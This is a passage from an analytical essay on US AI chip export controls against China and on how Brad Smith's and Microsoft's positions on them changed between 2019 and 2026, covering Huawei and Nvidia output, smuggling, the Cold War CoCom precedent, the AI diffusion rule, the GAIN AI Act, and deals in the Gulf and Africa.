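Chinese companies replaced lost American suppliers faster than American suppliers replaced lost Chinese customers. Crosignani and colleagues found that listed Chinese firms formed new ties with domestic suppliers, so their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Firms outside the United States that already sold to these Chinese companies also gained revenue, especially firms in countries allied with Washington. Crosignani and colleagues give ASML as an example of such a firm.

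China's replacements for American AI chips are not as good as the originals, a difference that a count of suppliers doesn't show. Huawei's Ascend 910C, its main AI chip of 2025, performs about 800 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs about 990 trillion, and its B200, released in 2024, performs about 2,250 trillion.

The difference in output is larger still. Kessler, the export control chief, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, when Nvidia was selling millions. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that the chips Huawei made in 2025 had about 5 percent of the total computing power of Nvidia's, and he expected the figure to drop to 2 percent by 2027. Huawei could fall further behind even if its output grows quickly, because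 Nvidia's is growing faster. China's chipmakers lack the most advanced chip-printing machines, and since December 2024 the United States has also restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.

Smith's argument looks better over a longer period. In 2019 he complained that the United States was denying Huawei chips and an operating system. Huawei has since written its own operating system and now competes with Google and Apple in software. *Rethinking Export Controls*, a paper from the Wilson Center's Kissinger Institute, warns that officials who judge American power by market share may be relying on "mirage" chokepoints, and that controls can prompt Chinese firms to innovate in new directions.

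The same could happen with AI chips, and the popularity of Chinese models could contribute. Five of the eight leading open models that Kress named to investors in August 2026 were Chinese: Qwen, Kimi, GLM, DeepSeek and MiniMax. They run on Nvidia's chips today, but Nvidia warns in its annual report that demand for its products could fall if developers run open models on competitors' hardware. If Huawei's chips become good enough for that, American companies may have to compete in third countries with a rival that their own government helped build up.

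### The shortage in China

Supporters see the gap in computing power as the best evidence that the controls work. Pilz and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the large AI systems they could identify, and China about 15 percent. They could identify only a minority of the world's systems, and Chinese owners have reasons not to disclose theirs, but China would need a great many hidden machines to close a gap that large.

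Chinese developers have described the shortage themselves. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek acknowledged that the model had less world knowledge than the best American models because it had been trained with less computing power. Justin Lin, who then led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at under 20 percent. He said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote much of its own to research. These admissions are fairly credible because a company looking for customers and investors gains little by saying it will probably stay behind.

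DeepSeek is also the critics' favourite example. It trained its V3 model, which came close to the best American models of late 2024, on only about 2,000 of Nvidia's H800 chips. Crosignani and colleagues mention its success as a reason to doubt that the controls protect the American lead. But Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until October 2023, so V3 is better evidence against the first version of the rules than against the later ones.

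Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. That is a short delay for a country with so much less computing power. Chinese developers have made up some of the difference by using more efficient methods, renting chips abroad, and learning from published American research and the outputs of American models. The United States was also ahead in AI before it restricted any chips, so the controls can't account for the whole seven months.

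### Is the loss worth paying?

Officials could accept that the controls did all the harm Smith warned of and still defend them, because they did not adopt them to make American companies richer. Sullivan called export controls "a new strategic asset" that could impose costs on adversaries and over time weaken them on the battlefield. Economic theory allows for this trade-off. Crosignani and colleagues cite one model in which controls can be the best policy for a dominant country even though they destroy some of its companies' value, and another in which broad restrictions on semiconductors raise that country's welfare. On this view, the $130 billion loss should be weighed against what the controls achieved.

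Smuggling reduces what the United States gains from the controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Huawei also obtained large numbers of processor dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, through a company that hid the real customer.

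Washington has also weakened its own case for the controls. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a 2025 study in the *Texas National Security Review*, the Trump administration let the H20 chip back into China in August 2025, reportedly in exchange for easier access to critical minerals. If a chip is dangerous in the Chinese military's hands, a minerals deal does not make it safe. American suppliers bear the cost of the rule even if the government later trades it away.

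The controls can still be useful despite these losses. A smuggled chip costs more and arrives later, and a Chinese laboratory can't plan a very large data centre around shipments that customs officers may seize. The security case requires only a useful delay. Deciding how much delay would justify the losses requires a judgement about the risk of war, which can't be made from studies of share prices.

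### The Cold War comparison

From 1949 to 1994, the United States tried something similar through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, working with Japan and most of its NATO allies to keep military and dual-use technology from the Soviet bloc. *Hard Then, Harder Now* concludes that CoCom's list of controlled goods kept growing, that the Soviet Union obtained key technologies anyway, and that enforcement caused bitter quarrels among allies. It predicts that all of these problems will return with China.

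By the early 1980s, about a thousand KGB agents were working to steal foreign technology. The Defense Department calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 years within about a decade. Two allied companies, Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway, also sold the Soviets milling machines that made their submarines' propellers quieter. Toshiba agreed to the sale after learning that French firms were already selling similar equipment.

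Even so, the study cites two assessments that CoCom had some effect. The economist Philip Hanson judged that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development because it delayed progress. A Pentagon official estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years.

Much of that lead came about because Soviet factories struggled to use the technology they did obtain. The managers of one chemical plant, for example, made their British suppliers rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to say which way to turn the valve and how many times. Chinese firms are far better at absorbing foreign technology and improving on it, so controls of the same strength should delay China less. China is also a major trading partner of America's allies, so they have more to lose by joining the controls.

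The present controls have an advantage that CoCom lacked. Many Western firms could make a milling machine, but only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a few companies in friendly countries supply most of the other essential tools.

The comparison with the Soviet Union is weakest on Smith's concern about harm to the United States. The Soviet Union was never an important customer for American technology companies, so they had little to lose by ending sales there. But China provided a fifth of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2024.

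## How did Smith's own position change?

Between 2019 and 2026 Smith largely stopped trying to persuade Washington and Beijing to open their technology markets to each other. Instead, he urged Washington to help American companies win customers everywhere else. He still argued that export controls should depend on who uses a technology and how. But although he objected in 2019 to cutting a Chinese company off from American chips, by 2025 he accepted that China should not get the best ones.

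### From the "tech cold war" to TikTok

In December 2019, three months after their book came out, Smith and Browne took up the Cold War comparison in a LinkedIn essay on ten technology issues for the 2020s, one of which was "A Tech Cold War". In a passage that GeekWire quoted, they likened American efforts to contain Chinese technology to the earlier effort to contain Russian ideology and influence. They also wrote that officials in Washington and Beijing were preparing for tensions to harden, whereas their book had said an iron curtain across the Pacific would be hard to build.

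The next month Smith told a conference in Seattle that he had asked a senior American official whether a technology cold war was coming, and that the official thought it had already begun. According to GeekWire, Smith said both countries made it harder for the other's companies to enter their markets, and that it would be naive to expect this to change soon, despite the trade deal the two governments had signed that week. He also set limits of his own by not offering Microsoft's facial recognition software in China. He was firmest about research, insisting that scientists must go on publishing basic work in fields such as machine learning and quantum computing, even though the United States had blacklisted some Chinese universities, which complicated matters for Microsoft's researchers.

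Later in 2020 Microsoft tried and failed to buy the American operations of TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. In the 2021 paperback of their book, Smith and Browne concluded from the talks that a foreign service could run in a domestic data centre under strict security, privacy and safety controls, with enough visibility for local officials to be satisfied that the controls worked. They offered this as a model for cases where the US government wanted technology trade with China to continue "but in a more controlled manner", as GeekWire reported.

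Smith's 2019 idea about exports was to make a product acceptable by controlling how it operated, and the TikTok model applied the same idea to imports. Microsoft already worked in a similar way in China, where a local company, 21Vianet, runs its Azure cloud service. The model did less to address concerns about ownership. American officials worried about who controlled TikTok's recommendations as well as where it stored its data, and in January 2026 ByteDance transferred the American business to a joint venture in which it kept a stake of less than a fifth.

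Smith also hoped the two countries would still work together on technology in three areas. He wanted multinationals such as Volkswagen and Starbucks to be able to use Azure in China as they did elsewhere, and he wanted cooperation on climate technology and basic research. None of this required China to let American companies sell to ordinary Chinese customers, even though limits on such sales had been one of the book's main complaints. Smith left the larger question to the two governments.

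### The AI diffusion rule

Smith addressed Microsoft's essay *The golden opportunity for American AI* (2025) to the incoming Trump administration. He described a race between the United States and China to spread their technology to other countries, and expected the country that moved first and fastest to win. He asked for "pragmatic" export controls that would protect chips in secure data centres but let American companies expand abroad quickly.

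Ten days later the outgoing Biden administration announced the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies such as Canada and Britain faced few limits, while rivals such as China and Russia could buy no advanced chips, as GZERO Media explained. Most other countries fell into the second tier, where the standard cap on each country's imports was a combined performance score of 790 million over the three years to 2027. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the cap allowed roughly 50,000 of them.

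Large cloud companies could apply for a special status that exempted them from the country caps. An American company with this status had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States. It could put no more than a quarter outside the first tier, and no more than 7 percent in any one second-tier country. Microsoft planned to spend more than half of that year's $80 billion AI data centre budget in the United States, so it would probably have met the first condition easily. The 7 percent limit was a greater obstacle for a company planning large projects in places like the Gulf.

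Smith attacked the rule on 27 February in Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*. The rule's second tier included Switzerland, Poland, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates, where Microsoft had significant data-centre operations. He argued that customers there needed to know they could buy more computing power in future, and that if they doubted it they would turn to China, making the rule "a gift" to China's AI sector. He added that the caps would also hurt American factories, because Microsoft's data centres in Poland used backup generators made in Indiana.

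Smith wanted the administration to change the rule but keep its security standards for data centres and its restrictions on how customers could use AI. He also wanted the Commerce Department to have more resources for enforcement. This is close to what he proposed in 2019, except that the rules would now protect sales to third countries while keeping advanced chips away from China.

The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025, two days before most of the requirements took effect, that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally remove the rule until November 2026. Smith can claim only part of the credit, because Nvidia had also objected, and even Gina Raimondo, the Biden official responsible for the rule, told reporters that she expected the next administration might change it, according to Axios.

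### The adoption argument

Smith made his new case most fully to the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025. In remarks quoted by Tech Policy Press, he said the main factor in whether the United States or China won was whose technology the rest of the world adopted most broadly. CGTN, the Chinese state broadcaster, reported his point that 78 percent of the world's people live in neither country in *Microsoft president* (2025).

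Smith argued that the first AI supplier to reach a country has a lasting advantage. A country that builds its services on one supplier's platform will probably stay with it, because each new user and application makes the platform more useful. In his written testimony, *Winning the AI race*, he cited telecommunications as an example. Western companies set the early standards, but Huawei, with Chinese subsidies, sold its equipment across much of the developing world and became hard to remove. Smith argued that American export controls that make supply slow or uncertain would give China the same chance with AI.

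Part of this change comes from Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who published *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* in 2024. Smith found the book when his son, who worked at the RAND Corporation, brought a copy on a visit. Microsoft then bought 600 copies, and Smith gave one to its chief executive, as he told Ding in the "Jeffrey Ding" episode of his podcast, *Tools and Weapons*.

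Ding studied why one country pulled ahead in each of three industrial revolutions. Ding thinks that how widely a country used a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, mattered more than whether it dominated the fastest-growing new industry, which is the usual explanation. Britain gained more from iron machinery than from cotton textiles. In the late nineteenth century the United States overtook its rivals because it trained many ordinary mechanical engineers who could put machine tools to work. Germany also trained plenty of engineers, but with less practical experience. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics, but the United States spread computing through its economy faster because its universities taught computer science more widely.

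Smith's testimony gives the same history and draws the same lesson about training. But Ding's theory concerns adoption within a country, so it does not cover Smith's claim about exports. Ding told Smith that a country trying to adopt technology widely "shouldn't be that concerned about who is supplying" it, and that China was slowing itself down by insisting on its own suppliers. Smith agreed that a country need not make its own chips if it has a secure source. Under Ding's theory, an Ethiopian business that uses Chinese AI well helps Ethiopia's economy, and the United States loses only a sale. Smith needs the separate claim about network effects to show that the lost sale matters so much.

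That claim is weaker for AI models than for phone networks. Replacing Huawei's equipment means sending workers to thousands of masts, but a developer can often switch from one AI model to another in an afternoon. Data centres and the business software built around them are harder to replace, so the argument is strongest for cloud services, which Microsoft sells.

### Chips, the Gulf and Africa

In 2025 Microsoft publicly supported a bill to restrict chip sales to China, according to BusinessWorld's *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia's exports to China, WSJ reports*. The bill, the GAIN AI Act, would have required chipmakers to certify that they had met American demand before they could get a licence to sell advanced processors to China, as Outlook Business' *Amazon Joins Microsoft to Push AI Bill* explained. With chips in short supply, few could have done so. The bill also made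 no exception for the kind of customer Smith had wanted to protect in 2019, so a hospital in Shanghai would have had to wait behind American buyers regardless of how it planned to use the chips.

Microsoft had an obvious interest in a law that would give it priority in buying American chips. The Washington Post published another explanation, that American cloud companies feared Alibaba and Huawei would use the best American chips to compete with them in other countries. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) argued that the bill would speed up China's own AI efforts and prevent American chipmakers from getting a fair market price. The second point is close to Smith's old warning about lost foreign sales, though it concerned Nvidia's sales. White House officials urged Congress to reject the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress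 to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025), and Congress left it out of that December's defence act.

Smith was trying to get American chips exported to the Gulf. Microsoft had invested $1.5 billion in G42, the Emirati AI company, in 2024, and Smith joined G42's board. In *The Golden Opportunity for American AI featuring Brad Smith* (2025), an interview with CSIS, a Washington research institute on whose board he also sits, he compared the arrangement to American treaties on nuclear power. Those treaties let a country buy reactors if it agrees not to make bombs or pass the material on. Inspectors can count chips much as they count fuel rods, though it is harder to tell what a remote customer is computing on them.

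In September 2025 the Commerce Department approved licences for Microsoft to ship Nvidia chips to the UAE under "stringent" safeguards, according to Fortune's *Microsoft to send Nvidia's top AI chips to the UAE* (2025). The licences covered the equivalent of more than 60,400 A100 chips, part of a planned $15.2 billion investment by 2030, as Semafor's *Microsoft expands in UAE with $15.2B in investment* (2025) reported. Smith had worried in 2019 that a quarrel between the United States and China would make other countries distrust both, but in the UAE Microsoft gained because G42 had chosen the American side.

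Smith was more worried about Africa. In the CSIS interview, he said he wanted American AI to reach Africa before Chinese AI "rules the continent", and suggested that G42 could build data centres there with help from development banks. By January 2026 he was warning that American companies were losing ground. heise's *Microsoft warns of China's dominance in emerging markets* gives Microsoft's figures for DeepSeek's market share: 18 percent in Ethiopia, 17 percent in Zimbabwe, 43 percent in Russia and 56 percent in Belarus. A year earlier, Smith had written that American companies had better technology at every level, but OODA Loop's *Microsoft warns that China is winning AI race outside the west* reports that he told the Financial Times China had more than one competitive open model.

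The high shares in Russia and Belarus, where American services are restricted, fit Smith's claim that customers who can't get American technology will turn to China. The African figures have more to do with price. DeepSeek's models are free to download, and looser export controls would not make an American subscription affordable in Addis Ababa.

### Microsoft's own retreat from China

While Smith was making these arguments, Microsoft was reducing its business in China. It closed at least 15 branch offices and joint ventures in five years, and in 2023 it considered leaving altogether, according to AsiaOne's *Microsoft retreats in China* (2026). Some executives thought the return was too small to justify the political risk. Chinese purchasing rules favoured domestic software, and American export controls made it harder to expand Microsoft's AI and cloud services in the country.

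The research laboratory in Beijing stayed open, but with limits. The New York Times reported in January 2024 that Microsoft had barred it from working on quantum computing and facial recognition. Smith defended keeping the lab, saying that countries succeed by learning from the rest of the world. That May, the company offered several hundred engineers in China the chance to move to other countries, including the United States and Australia. When members of Congress questioned Smith the following month about Microsoft's presence in China, he said it protected the information of American companies operating there and helped Microsoft learn from abroad. He had called for a similar approach in 2021.

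In July 2025 ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, embarrassed Microsoft by reporting that its engineers in China were helping to maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems. American "digital escorts" entered the engineers' commands, but often lacked the expertise to tell whether they were safe. Microsoft ended the practice within days. In 2019 Smith had presented the international make-up of American technology as a strength, and for ordinary products it may be. But Microsoft should have known that a military network was different, since Smith had asked officials in the book to separate sensitive uses from harmless ones.

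Microsoft handled DeepSeek more carefully. Smith told the Senate in May 2025 that the company did not let its employees use DeepSeek's app, because data could go to China and Chinese propaganda could shape the answers. Yet Microsoft offered a DeepSeek model to customers on Azure, where it could test the model and keep the data on its own machines. Smith and Browne had proposed the same arrangement for TikTok. It also lets an African company use a Chinese model while paying an American cloud provider.

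Constantin (2026) reported in *Microsoft cuts hundreds of Azure cloud jobs in China* that Microsoft cut another 200 to 400 Azure jobs in Beijing and Shanghai in June 2026, its third reduction in China in two years. The company has stayed in China partly for the engineers. According to AsiaOne, it also earns money from Chinese companies such as ByteDance, which need Western technology to run their businesses abroad.

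### Did he change his mind?

One reading, which his language supports, is that Smith went from warning against a split to competing within one. In the book, he and Browne wanted a steadier relationship with China, while his 2025 essay and testimony are about beating it. Part of the change may be tactical, since he was addressing a Trump administration and a Republican Senate that wanted to hear about winning.

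But he never turned against trade with China as such, and Microsoft still depends on some of it. In 2026 the administration was preparing to ban new Chinese optical transceivers, the parts that let servers exchange data over fibre-optic cables. Chinese companies hold two-thirds of the world market, and some data centres need millions of the devices. Microsoft was among the companies that urged the White House to stop the ban, according to AsiaOne's *Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data centre tech* (2026). The companies argued that the ban could delay new data centres and badly damage America's lead over China in AI. This repeats the book's argument about shared supply chains, but now as a reason for how to win the AI race.

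Smith also still complains about secretive government. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, citing a cybersecurity risk, used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw two AI models worldwide. Fortune (2026) reported that Smith agreed the concern was real but objected that the government was regulating advanced AI without the proper tools. He had been less willing to trust officials about Huawei, but in both cases he wanted them to act under clear rules.

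The other reading is that Smith always wanted open markets for American technology. This explains his objections to the Huawei ban and the diffusion rule, and his shift towards the Gulf and Africa once China looked closed. It does not explain Microsoft's support for the GAIN AI Act, which would have closed a market to Nvidia. Microsoft's interests as a cloud company explain that better. It wants plenty of chips, cheap parts and as many foreign customers as possible, and it gains when Chinese cloud companies can't get enough chips.

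Smith's expectations changed more than his principles. By January 2020 he doubted that the United States and China would open their markets to each other, and by 2021 he was asking for only a few links between them. After that he looked for growth elsewhere. His position did reverse on chips for China. In 2019 he compared Huawei without American components to a hotel without beds, but in 2025 Microsoft backed a bill that would have made Chinese buyers wait until every American customer had been served.
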